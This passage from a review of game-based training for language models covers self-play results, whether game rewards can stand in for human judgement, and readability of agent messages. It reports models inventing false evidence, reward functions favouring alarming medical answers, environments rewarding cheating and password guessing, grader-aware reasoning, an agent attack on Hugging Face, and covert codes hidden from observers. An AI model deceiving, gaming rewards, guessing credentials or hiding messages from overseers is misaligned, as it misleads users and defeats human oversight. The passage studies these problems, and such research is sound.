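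The standard method never received the imposter's identity as a training signal, so the doubled win rate reflects the value of that information at least as much as the value of conversation. The result is good evidence that training on a hidden answer in a game can teach a model to draw conclusions from what it sees and hears, but weak evidence that rewarding messages teaches a model to speak. The other players in these tests were also all models.

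### Four ways the talk went wrong

In the first versions of this training, the models often began filling their discussions with random tokens instead of English within a few iterations, and stopped improving. This happened when the KL penalty, which keeps the models close to the original model, was too weak. A stronger penalty fixed the problem, but its strength needed careful tuning.

A stranger failure appeared when all the crewmates learned at the same time. Sometimes they all learned to produce a blank line when their turn came. The imposter had not learned to do this and kept talking, so the crewmates voted out whoever spoke. In other runs they all stayed in the starting room, where they would witness any murder, and voted out anyone who left. These strategies won nearly every game in the first round of training, but an imposter that knew about them could have stayed silent or stayed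 in the room too.

Silence had become a private signal that a player was a crewmate. To prevent this, the researchers froze one crewmate at a version trained only to listen. It keeps talking whatever the others do, so voting out whoever speaks would sometimes eject an ally and would no longer be a good strategy. A frozen listener in a referential game helps for the same reason.

The third failure came from the way the model acts in the game. To move or do a task, it picks a token that stands for that action. Reinforcement learning made these tokens more probable everywhere, and they began to turn up in the discussions in place of words. The researchers added a loss for predicting what the player will observe next:

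$$L_{\text{world}}=-\log\pi(o_{t+1}\mid\tau_t,a_t)$$

The observation $o_{t+1}$ that follows action $a_t$ is English text, such as a description of who is in the room, so this loss continues to train the model to write ordinary sentences. As a side effect, the crewmates' messages came to resemble the observations, as in "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)", so a partner could understand them more easily.

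Sarkar and colleagues found no way to stop the models from inventing evidence. In one game, Green announced that Red had killed Blue, although Blue was alive and spoke next. Red was the imposter, and the others voted Red out. A false story that raises belief in the true imposter earns the same reward as a true one, so the reward gives a model no reason to be honest. This matters for any plan to teach values through games. Crewmates who had not seen the murder also tended to support whatever others claimed, and imposters sometimes exploited this by accusing someone else. The researchers were unsure whether the false statements came from a small model's poor memory or would persist in larger models.

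Training also made the models worse at predicting words in stories, though this was a milder drawback. After learning only to listen, the 1.5-billion-parameter model identified the imposter 62% of the time, up from 20%, but its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of this skill, rose from 6.2 to 7.3. For a 169-million-parameter model, perplexity rose from 27.5 to 45.1.

### Cooperative word games

A model could improve at a single game such as Among Us without learning anything useful elsewhere. *PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) provides an environment with 15 dialogue games to test how far practice at games carries over. In Taboo, for example, one player has to get another to say "ugly" without using words such as "unattractive". A program relays the messages, enforces the rules and scores the result, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

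The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven games: Taboo, two games about pictures or grids, a game about keeping track of shared and private information, and three versions of the word puzzle Wordle. They held out the other eight, which include the word game Codenames, a text adventure and several games about navigating a map. The score for a set of games is the percentage the model completed within the rules, multiplied by its average quality in those games. Before training, the model completed 58.5% of the training games at an average quality of 33.15 out of 100, for a score of $0.585\times33.15=19.4$.

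They compared three kinds of training:

- **Imitation.** The model learned from about 7,000 successful games that other models had played.
- **Preferences.** After imitation, the model learned from pairs in which one game, or one turn, was better than another, using Direct Preference Optimization.
- **Online play.** For each starting position, the model played the game eight times, taking every role itself. An algorithm called GRPO compared each attempt with the average of the eight and made the better ones more likely.

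In the table, the scores for the training games come from new rounds of those games. The last two columns show scores on standard tests that involve no game.

| Training | Training games | Held-out games | General questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| Imitation, then preferences between games | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 68.4 |
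| Imitation, then preferences between turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 70.8 |
| Online play | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| Imitation, then online play | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 75.8 |

Imitation improved performance on the training games most, but it lowered scores on held-out games, general questions and following instructions. It slightly raised scores on other tests of reasoning, social understanding and formal knowledge of language. Online play improved performance on the training games less, but it also helped with games the model had never practised. It neither lowered scores on the standard tests nor meaningfully raised them. Combining imitation and play lowered the score on a group of logic and reasoning tests from 39.2 to 33.4.

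Much of the improvement on held-out games came from following the rules more often. The share of games the model completed rose from 54.5% to 67.4%, while its quality score rose from 45.1 to 50.3. If only the completion rate had changed, the overall score would have risen from 24.6 to 30.4, about three fifths of the actual gain. A model that stops breaking a game's format is more useful, but it hasn't necessarily become better at making itself understood.

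The contrast between play and imitation may also depend on model size. When Horst and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama by imitation, its score on held-out games rose from 47.4 to 54.4, but its score on general questions fell from 60.6 to 44.9. They lacked the resources to run online play at that size.

Later work on the same games has mostly added evidence about imitation. In 2026 the LM Playschool Challenge invited teams to improve small models in this environment. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (Huq and Madhyastha, 2026) describes an entry that trained the two-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B in three stages, without reinforcement learning. The first stage trained the model on 20,202 successful games by other models, and the share of games it completed rose from 29% to 86%. The second split these games into about 106,000 single turns so that the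 model practised choosing the next move, and its quality score rose from 53 to 64. In the third, a larger model graded 1,000 of the turns and wrote faulty versions of others for the small model to correct, and the quality score reached 69. Over the three stages, the overall score on the public games rose from 13.1 to 57.1.

In the competition's official test, this entry gained 32.9 points on hidden rounds of familiar games but only 6.5 on unfamiliar ones. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) reports the official results for all 11 entries. Seven scored lower on unfamiliar games than the models they started from. The four that improved all started from the two-billion-parameter model, which scored 3.7 on those games. The best of the four reached 15.6, still below the 18.0 that a model twice the size scored without further training.

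Li's own entry shows how narrow the learning can be. After broad imitation, Li trained the model to avoid specific mistakes in Wordle, such as repeating a guess. Three variants of Wordle accounted for more than four fifths of the model's improvement on unfamiliar games. One stage used the model's own play, pairing better and worse moves from games that branched at the same point. This stage raised the overall score by 3.0 points in one comparison and lowered it by 2.1 in another.

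### Playing against a copy

Two cooperating players can both gain from a private code. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to go along with a code that helps the other. If the opponent is a copy of the model, it also improves as the model does, which keeps the game difficult. Competitive self-play therefore appeals to researchers who want to improve reasoning rather than conversation.

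An early example is *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, by Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024). In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to trick a defender into saying it. The defender wins by announcing the right word before saying it by accident. A program checks the transcript, and the loser's penalty equals the winner's reward. The models of the time couldn't follow the rules reliably, so they first imitated games that GPT-4 had played on 30,000 words. They then went through three rounds of training against copies of themselves, learning only from the winner's moves. This training also included ordinary instruction examples to protect their general abilities.

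Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, dropped the imitation stage and used tic-tac-toe, a small poker game called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation over resources. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. One complication is that the two sides of a game may not have equal chances, so the training keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results for each game $G$ and each side $p$, and learns from the difference:

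$$A=R-b_{G,p}$$

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. As with the silent crewmates, the text disappeared because the reward did not depend on it directly.

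Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Zero*, returned to pictures, with a game in which four civilians see an image and a spy sees a blank. All five give clues about the image in two rounds, and the civilians then vote on who the spy is. If $v_s$ is the number of votes for the spy, $v_j$ the number for civilian $j$ and $\bar v_c$ the average for the four civilians, the rewards for the clues are

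$$r_s=-0.1\,(v_s-\bar v_c),\qquad r_j=\frac{0.1}{4}(v_s-\bar v_c)-0.1\,(v_j-\bar v_c)$$

Suppose the spy gets three votes and one civilian gets one. Civilians average 0.25 votes each, so the spy loses 0.275. The three civilians without votes earn about 0.094 each, and the one with a vote loses 0.006. The five rewards add up to zero. A separate reward trains the voting: 1 for naming the spy, −1 for naming someone else and −0.5 for answering that it isn't clear. A civilian who guesses blindly among the four other players has an expected reward of $0.25-0.75=-0.5$, the same as for answering that it isn't clear, so naming a player is the better choice only if the clues make the civilian more accurate than chance.

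People designed all these games, and a handful of games soon offers little new. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models invent more. One model writes the rules and another turns them into code, inside a fixed template that handles scoring and hidden information. A model from a different family then codes the same rules independently, and a program discards the game if the two implementations ever give different results. This produced 26 new games. The full collection has 336 versions, including the three games from SPIRAL and variations on all 29, such as larger boards.

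With so many versions, each one comes up only a few times, too rarely for a reliable average of its own. GameSmith therefore blends two estimates of the result to expect:

$$b=\frac{K\,\bar y+\kappa\,m}{K+\kappa}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average result of the $K$ other attempts at the same game from the same side, $m$ is a prediction from the rest of the collection, and $\kappa$ is 4. When $K$ is also 4, $\bar y$ and $m$ count equally. If $\bar y$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 0.1, the expected result is 0.3, so a win, which scores 1, is 0.7 better than expected before a further correction for the position in the game.

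### How much did the play add?

The table shows average scores on tests outside the games. Each study chose its own tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Games | Starting model | Before | After self-play | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Taboo | LLaMA-2-7B | 49.2 | 52.6 | 51.2: imitation of GPT-4's games, then instruction examples |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7: imitation of 25,000 expert games |
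| SPIRAL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 25.0: the same |
| Vision-Zero | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.1 | 44.3 | 43.0: training on data from arcade-style games |
| Vision-Zero | InternVL3-8B | 34.7 | 36.5 | 35.2: reinforcement learning on labelled questions |
| GameSmith | Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 64.9 | 62.5: imitation of a larger model's games only |

Self-play beat the comparison in every row, but usually by much less than the total gain. GameSmith's model improved by 19.4 points, of which 17.0 came from imitating games that the larger Qwen3-32B had played against itself. Across the four models in the study, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points to the gain from imitation. In Adversarial Taboo, self-play led the comparison by 1.4 points, and by about one point for a second model, Baichuan-2-13B.

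SPIRAL's gain of 10.5 points is the most impressive result for play alone, but it came from a model that had only been pretrained. Such models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while among models that had already had post-training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4. A likely explanation is that a pretrained model knows a good deal that it doesn't yet use when it answers, and almost any practice in working through a problem brings some of it out.

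In GameSmith, training Qwen3-4B-Base on a larger model's moves without its written reasoning lowered the average score from 45.5 to 28.8. Including the reasoning raised it from 45.5 to 62.5, and training on the same amount of reasoning about ordinary problems, with no games, raised it to 60.8. For another model, Mistral-Nemo, the ordinary problems worked better than the games by 5.8 points. However, those problems came from annotated collections, while the games needed no annotation, so games can save labels even when they improve a model no more than ordinary problems do.

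Li and colleagues also trained models on SPIRAL's three games, first by imitation and then by self-play. Self-play added between 0.2 and 1.9 points. SPIRAL had no imitation stage, so this isn't a direct replication, but it suggests that models learn much the same thing from both kinds of training, and that self-play adds little after imitation of a strong model. On the new games, SPIRAL's method of averaging slightly lowered the scores of two of the four models.

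Vision-Zero has the most direct comparison with human labels. The researchers trained InternVL3 models with the same settings, either through the game or on a collection of labelled questions. The game-trained model's average score was 1.3 points higher at 8 billion parameters and 2.0 points higher at 14 billion, where training on the labelled questions had slightly lowered the average. These leads are modest, and the comparison covers only one collection of labelled questions.

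The choice of opponent also affected the results. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent, a small version of Gemini, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than in self-play. They think it learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. Easy ways to win stop working against an opponent that also learns, and in self-play the model kept winning about half its games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. In cooperative games, by contrast, keeping the partner fixed helped.

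Cheng and colleagues also tried self-play on two games without an adversary, Twenty Questions and a game of guessing a city. The resulting models scored 47.8 and 48.8 respectively, both lower than the untrained LLaMA-2-7B. Training the model to imitate games of Twenty Questions had already lowered its score to 46.4, and self-play partly restored it. In the city game, imitation had helped slightly and self-play undid the gain, probably because the game covers such a narrow range of topics.

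### What people still supplied

No one wrote answers for the models or rated their outputs during the play stages, but people had already contributed a great deal, directly or through other models.

| Training | Starting model | Examples besides its own play | Rules and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among Us | Pretrained on text | None | Researchers' version of an existing game |
| Playpen, online play | Already follows instructions | None | Researchers' games and scoring programs |
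| Three-stage training | Already follows instructions | Other models' successful games | The same |
| Adversarial Taboo | Pretrained on text | GPT-4's games; instruction examples | Existing game, researchers' scoring |
| SPIRAL | Pretrained, or already instruction-tuned | None | Existing games with fixed results |
| Vision-Zero | Already follows instructions | None; some images came from human collections | Adapted party game, researchers' scoring |
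| GameSmith | Pretrained, or already instruction-tuned | A larger model's games | Model-written rules in researchers' templates |

Every model in the table had learned language from human text, so none of this work supports the strong claim. The work does support a version of the middle claim, in which play after pretraining replaces some human labels. The labels it replaced were mostly worked examples and questions with known answers. These studies did not compare play with the preference judgements used in RLHF.

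The scoring also involves more human judgement than a win or a loss suggests, because somebody had to decide that the crewmates should predict the imposter's identity. Sarkar and colleagues regard the scoring's dependence on the task as a key limitation. The idea applies to other games with a hidden answer, but not to open-ended requests.

### Better reasoning or better communication?

Most of the outside tests measure mathematics, logic and knowledge, and a game can improve these without teaching the model to communicate. In SPIRAL, training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 34.0 to 43.4, almost as much as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker players only check, bet, call or fold, so the model improved without explaining itself to a partner.

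To look for habits that might have carried over from the games to mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 sort the model's written reasoning into types. Late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, and calculations of expected value in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The overlap makes transfer plausible but doesn't prove it, since the model could have drawn on the same pretraining for both. GameSmith's gains also suggest that the games mainly improve reasoning. After learning to imitate the games, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 28.5 points on logic and 18.9 on tracking positions and objects, but by only 6.7 on knowledge.

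There is much less evidence that communication improves. Playpen's online training barely raised the score on a group of tests of social and conversational understanding, from 57.2 to 57.5. In Among Us, rewarding speech added little once the crewmates had learned to listen. Similarly, in Vision-Zero, training only the votes worked better on one reasoning test than training only the clues, and alternating between them worked best. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward for clues depends on the voters, so the model learns little from it while they can't tell a good clue from a bad one.

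Competition can also reward misleading messages. The attacker in Adversarial Taboo benefits when the defender doesn't recognize the purpose of the conversation, and the spy in Vision-Zero benefits from sounding as if it has seen the picture. Even the civilians have to write messages that other civilians can understand without revealing too much to the spy. Over successive rounds of Adversarial Taboo, both players learned to win with less communication, but Cheng and colleagues did not establish whether the players had also learned to bluff or cheat.

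## Can success in a game stand in for human judgement?

A listener's success in a game shows only that the message had its intended effect. Games can also reward deception, such as the invented accusations in Among Us. People who ask an assistant for advice need to understand the answer, but they also want it to be helpful, honest and acceptable to them. RLHF contractors can weigh all of this when they compare two answers.

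### Two answers with the same effect

Suppose someone asks an assistant what a positive result on a screening test means. The disease affects one person in 100. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill will test positive, and so will 891 of the 9,900 who are healthy. The chance that a person with a positive result has the disease is

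$$\frac{90}{90+891}\approx0.09$$

or about one in eleven. The sensible next step is usually a second, more accurate test.

A developer could turn this into a game in which a model listener plays the patient. The speaker earns 1 if the listener books the second test and 0 otherwise. An honest speaker might write, "About one in eleven people with this result has the disease. Please book a second test." An alarming one might write, "You almost certainly have the disease. Please book a second test." The second answer is false, but both earn 1 if the listener books the test.

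The formula for the KL penalty shows what training does with such a tie. If $a$ and $b$ are two answers with average rewards $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the best speaker under a penalty of strength $\beta$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

With equal rewards, the last factor is 1, so the speaker keeps the original model's ratio. If that model was nine times as likely to give the honest answer as the other, the trained speaker will be too. But it learned this honesty from human text and labels before the game. Without the penalty, chance successes early in training can determine which answer the speaker ends up favoring.

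Suppose the listener books the test 80% of the time after the honest answer and 95% of the time after the alarming one. The game rewards bookings, so it favors frightening the patient. If these are the only two answers and the speaker starts out honest 90% of the time, a penalty of $\beta=0.1$ raises the share of alarming answers from 10% to 33%. With $\beta=0.05$, the share reaches 69%.

RLHF has the same weakness wherever people can't tell which answer is better. A contractor who doesn't know how common the disease is might prefer the alarming answer because it sounds more certain. But a contractor can still object to an answer that is cold, evasive or manipulative, even if those flaws don't change what the listener does.

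### What a listener could measure

The developer could improve the game by asking the listener to estimate the chance of disease, $q$, and subtracting $(q-0.09)^2$ from the reward. After the honest answer, the listener would estimate 9% and the speaker would still average 0.80. After the alarming answer, the listener might estimate 95%, and the speaker's average would fall from 0.95 to 0.21. This works because the program has the correct figure and the developer thought to ask the listener for it.

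| Quality of the answer | Could the listener's success measure it? |
|---|---|
| Clear wording | Yes, if the listener reads as people do |
| The right next step | Yes, once someone has decided what it is |
| An honest account of the risk | Yes, if the program has the figure and asks about it |
| Nothing important left out | Only for points that the listener must answer questions about |
| Attention to this patient's history and worries | Only if the simulated patient has them |
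| Kindness | No, if the listener acts the same way after a cold answer |
| Respect for the patient's own decision | No, and a reward for booking works against it |
| Refusal to help with something harmful | No, because clear harmful instructions also succeed |

Rewarding the speaker for a booking can conflict with respect for the patient's decision. If the second test is invasive, a well-informed patient might reasonably decline it, and the speaker would then earn nothing for a good explanation. Rewarding the listener's understanding instead would avoid this, but the developer has to notice the problem first.

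### Schaul's closed system

Some researchers expect games to do much more than save labels. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers how far an AI system could improve with no new information from outside. An observer outside the system judges how well the agent performs, but these judgements never reach the agent. It has to learn from substitutes inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul argues that the agent can master any capability if three conditions hold:

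1. **Feedback.** It tells the agent enough to learn from, and it stays aligned with what the observer wants.
2. **Coverage.** The agent's experience stays broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
3. **Scale.** The agent has enough capacity and computing power.

Even feedback that never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one doesn't guarantee coverage, because the agent may never try the better one. A speaker that never expresses a risk as "one in eleven" can't discover that patients understand that wording. Schaul sets the third condition aside because he expects computing power to keep growing.

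Schaul's hypothetical example is a closed system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The agent writes proofs, the program Lean checks them, and the agent receives a reward for each new verified proof of a statement on a list. The agent also collects lemmas, smaller results that it can reuse, until it can prove the hypothesis. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because a program can verify a proof.

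In 2024 he thought that no existing training method had good enough feedback for language in general. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but collecting them would bring outside input into a closed system. A reward model fitted to those preferences can run inside the system, but the agent can learn to exploit it.

Schaul therefore proposes language games, which he defines as sets of rules, expressible in code, under which players exchange language and each receive a numerical score at the end. He suggests using many narrow games because each needs a reliable score only for its own task, while a single game for everything would need a score that is reliable for every task. A "meta-critic" would select the games that do more good than harm. It could decide after the agent had played a game for a while, since noticing bad behaviour may be much easier than designing a game that prevents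 it. The agent might eventually write its own games, though Schaul leaves open whether this process would stay aligned.

### Who checks the games?

A meta-critic could save a great deal of labour. InstructGPT's contractors ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts. A meta-critic choosing among a few hundred games would make only a few hundred decisions, though each would take longer. But the choice requires knowledge of what people want, so a model making it would need aligned feedback of its own.

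Having many games doesn't break a tie that occurs in all of them. If game $i$ gives rewards $r_i$ and the meta-critic gives it weight $w_i$, then

$$r_i(a)=r_i(b)\ \text{for every } i\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sum_i w_i\,r_i(a)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(b)$$

whatever the weights. If no game responds to kindness, no selection of games can teach it. Flaws that differ from game to game may cancel out, but if every game pays the speaker for getting the listener to act, they all reward pressure.

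Mistakes in the scoring are also hard to find. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two models from the AI company Anthropic, describes training tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. As in a game, the environment determines the reward, though these tasks aren't conversations. Some tasks began at a login screen without giving the model a password, and rewarded it for guessing common ones such as "admin123". A later audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded cheating or left a way to cheat. Anthropic had tested new environments before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the ways to cheat.

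People spotted the problem fairly early in the training run by reviewing the model's behaviour, which supports Schaul's point that judging a game afterwards can be easier. But the model had already been learning from the faulty rewards, and the company removed the environments only from future runs. In a separate test with login screens, Mythos 5.1 and all the other Claude models tested tried to guess the credentials every time.

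Systems closer to Schaul's closed loop often take their feedback from the model itself. *SPELL* (2025) surveys the rewards these methods use: whether code runs correctly, whether the model's answers agree with each other, how confident it is, and how it judges its own work. Running code is an independent check, but the other three can reward a consistent mistake. For example, a model that told every patient with a positive result that they were almost certainly ill would be perfectly consistent. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) combines the game's reward with a score from the model itself and a KL term. *Search Self-play* (2025) checks the answers to its practice problems against retrieved documents, because earlier methods were limited by what the model already knew. This brings in outside information, but the documents can settle only questions of fact, not whether an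 answer is kind.

### Games as a path to superhuman intelligence

Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make a stronger claim for games. They argue that models trained on human examples and preferences tend to recombine what they already know, and that games can supply the novelty needed to go beyond human abilities. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of the data selected for training in round $t$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ measure the difference between two distributions. The model is in a "data reproduction trap" if

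$$\mathcal{D}(p_t,p_{t-1})\le\delta\quad\text{for every round } t$$

where $\delta$ is small. It escapes if the average difference over many rounds stays above some positive threshold.

Games are supposed to keep the data changing in several ways. Players switch between roles such as teacher, student and critic. Rewards cover different qualities, including correctness, creativity and ethical norms, and the rules change over time. Eventually people all over the world join in, so that they and the models learn from each other.

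The definition measures change, though, which isn't always improvement. If a model's English decayed into strings of "to me to me", its data would change a lot, and by the formula that could count as progress. Slow progress also counts as a trap under the formula, even though many small changes in one direction can add up to a large one. Wen and colleagues add that the new material should be targeted and instructive, but then someone has to judge which material is instructive, which is Schaul's feedback condition again.

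Schaul and Wen both wrote position papers and ran no experiments. In a table, Wen and colleagues give language games the highest rating on every criterion, ahead of self-play and current large-model training, but these ratings are their own judgements, not measurements. Their plan also still needs human feedback, since it relies on conversations with billions of users and on public scrutiny of what the models write.

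The experiments with SPIRAL, Vision-Zero and GameSmith tested only whether training on a few games can improve a model's scores on other tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also reports some transfer beyond games, but warns that self-play can produce brittle skills. These gains were mainly in reasoning, so they are weak evidence about whether a large collection of games would make a model honest or considerate.

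### A judge with written principles

AI feedback is a more direct substitute for human judgement. A model reads an answer and judges it by principles that people have written. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method to train an assistant to avoid harm:

1. A model that people's ratings had already trained to be helpful answers harmful requests, many of them written by crowdworkers.
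2. The model criticises its answer according to a principle and rewrites it, often several times. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions.
3. The new model writes two answers to each request, and a model chooses the better one according to a principle.
4. These choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a preference model, which then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

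About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels that would normally be collected for harmlessness. People still provided the labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should revise them.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison wasn't quite even, however, because the crowdworkers who supplied those labels had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, while those who compared the assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

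Anthropic still uses AI feedback, and more widely than in 2022. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Claude uses this document to write training conversations and model answers, and to rank possible responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors, so models now also help to write the principles. But the September 2026 system card reports that crowd workers still choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

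A judge can consider qualities that don't affect a listener's choice. In the medical example, a principle against exaggerating risks could break the tie between the two answers, if the judge can work out the risk. But a listener has the advantage of not knowing what the speaker knows. A judge that already understands the test result might accept an explanation that would confuse a patient.

A developer could therefore add the two scores together:

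$$R(m)=r_{\text{listener}}(m)+\lambda\,r_{\text{judge}}(m)$$

Suppose the judge scores the honest answer 0.9 and the alarming one 0.2, and the listener books the second test 80% of the time after the honest answer and 95% after the alarming one. The honest answer gets a higher reward only if $0.7\lambda>0.15$, so $\lambda$, the weight on the judge's score, must be above about 0.21. The game can't determine that weight, so the developer has to decide how many missed appointments an honest answer is worth.

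Judges have biases too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. A model may also learn what its judge rewards. During training, Mythos 5.1 sometimes mentioned a grader in its reasoning when the prompt didn't include one. By the end of training, this happened in about 5% of episodes in the alignment and harmlessness environments, and much more often in long coding tasks. In most cases, Anthropic didn't think the model was exploiting the grader.

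### Can people write their norms into the game?

Defenders of games can reply that the reward doesn't have to depend only on whether the listener acts. People can write rules that encourage honesty, such as the penalty for a wrong estimate of the risk. One such rule could cover thousands of test results, so writing it might take less labour than rating the answers one by one.

The rules can also give another player a reason to expose a lie. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. If one model tells the patient that illness is almost certain, the other can win by pointing out the false alarms. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, describes a 2024 study in which training models to win debates against each other improved the judge's accuracy. It also describes MATRIX, a method from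 the same year in which a model simulates social scenes to learn the possible consequences of its answers. Human evaluators found a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way better aligned with human values than GPT-4. This is the best evidence here that simulated interaction can teach a model something about acceptable behaviour. But the model had presumably learned from human text which consequences people dislike, and people still had to judge the result.

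Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. People's preferences can be inconsistent, according to the same review. If most raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward model can't reproduce those choices, because it gives each answer a single score. InstructGPT's contractors agreed only 73% of the time. People may also reward an answer for flattering them.

Random disagreement is the easier problem, because more ratings reduce it. Suppose one answer really is better and each contractor independently picks it with probability $p$. Two contractors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

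$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.73$$

which gives $p\approx0.84$. A majority of five such contractors would be right about 97% of the time. If the listener does the same thing after both answers, by contrast, no number of rounds will show which one people prefer.

More ratings don't help when the raters share a bias. Flattery might create such a bias, and the raters did share one in favour of evasive answers. Bai and colleagues' earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had encouraged this through their ratings, so the ratings couldn't show that it was a fault. The researchers recognised the fault because they wanted an assistant that explained its objections, and they then changed both the training and the instructions to the crowdworkers.

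## Can people still read what agents say to each other?

The researchers could recognise evasive answers as a fault because they could read them. When agents write mainly to each other, people may lose that ability. Suppose two agents buy supplies for a hospital. If one sends the other "k7 zor 40", the manager can't check the order. If it writes "order gloves as usual" and its partner has learned to order twice as many in response, the manager can read the message but will misunderstand it. And if the agents exchange numbers from inside their networks instead of words, then when too many gloves arrive, there may be no record of who decided what.

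Even readable messages are hard to check in bulk. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes an incident that year in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the evaluation organisation METR had about 1,300 transcripts, and the volume alone made it hard to work out what had happened.

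### Codes that models write on request

When prompted, current models can write messages that people can't follow. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had one model describe a picture so that another could find it among ten. They didn't train the models for this, but prompted the first one to use ordinary English, a compact code, or a covert code that its partner would understand but an observer would not. In the covert code, OpenAI's GPT-4o described a light-blue flag with yellow ovals in the middle as "Plo Rond Cen".

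Fifteen people then tried to find flags from GPT-4o's descriptions. Neither they nor the models in the table had the code's dictionary, and guessing would find the right flag 10% of the time.

| Description | Word limit | People | Another copy of GPT-4o | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 5 | 85% | 97% | 80% |
| Compact code | 1 | 43% | 71% | 47% |
| Covert code | 5 | 31% | 53% | 33% |

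The compact code scored low partly because it was limited to one word. When GPT-4o described flags to a copy of itself in ordinary English, cutting the limit from five words to one lowered success from 94% to 78%. The covert code is a fairer comparison because it had the same word limit as the English. People's success was 54 points lower with the covert code than with English, but the models' average also fell, by 47 points, so the code was obscure to almost any reader without the dictionary, whether a person or a model.

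Models can invent words under a tight length limit even when nobody asks for a code. When limited to one word of ordinary English, GPT-4o invented words in 14% of its descriptions of photographs and 64% of its descriptions of geometric shapes. When allowed two words, it invented almost none. The meanings of some invented words, such as "Surfdog", are easy to guess, but others, such as "Zylo", are not.

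In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026), Zhu, Peng and colleagues tried to save space by asking models to compress text for another model, whether or not humans could read it. The resulting style, which they call BabelTele, mixes abbreviations, symbols, emoji and words from several languages.

A readability formula classed 80% of the words in BabelTele versions of ten long passages as difficult, compared with 36% in the originals and 56% in ordinary summaries. The perplexity of the BabelTele text under Llama-3-8B was 177, compared with 10 for the originals and 11 for the summaries. These measures show that the text is unusual, but not that people can't understand it. The direct evidence comes from paid questionnaires, in which university students answered fewer questions correctly from BabelTele than from the originals and found it harder. Google's Gemini 3.1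 Pro still answered accurately from it.

Zhu and colleagues also had pairs of agents use BabelTele while working on research tasks. Two copies of Gemini used 39% fewer tokens and scored 96.6% as high as they did with uncompressed messages. Gemini paired with GPT-5.4 used 44% fewer tokens and scored 99.7% as high.

Short English summaries might have done nearly as well as BabelTele. In a separate test of agents' memory, full records used about 2,820 tokens per question and gave 64.8% accuracy. BabelTele used 1,382 tokens and gave 62.5%, while ordinary summaries used 1,366 and gave 61.1%. Giving up readability thus gained less than two points at about the same length. Compressed text may also take more reasoning to interpret. DeepSeek used 1.3 to 5.3 times as many reasoning tokens to answer questions about compressed stories as about the originals, depending on which model had compressed them.

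### What changed in Diplomacy

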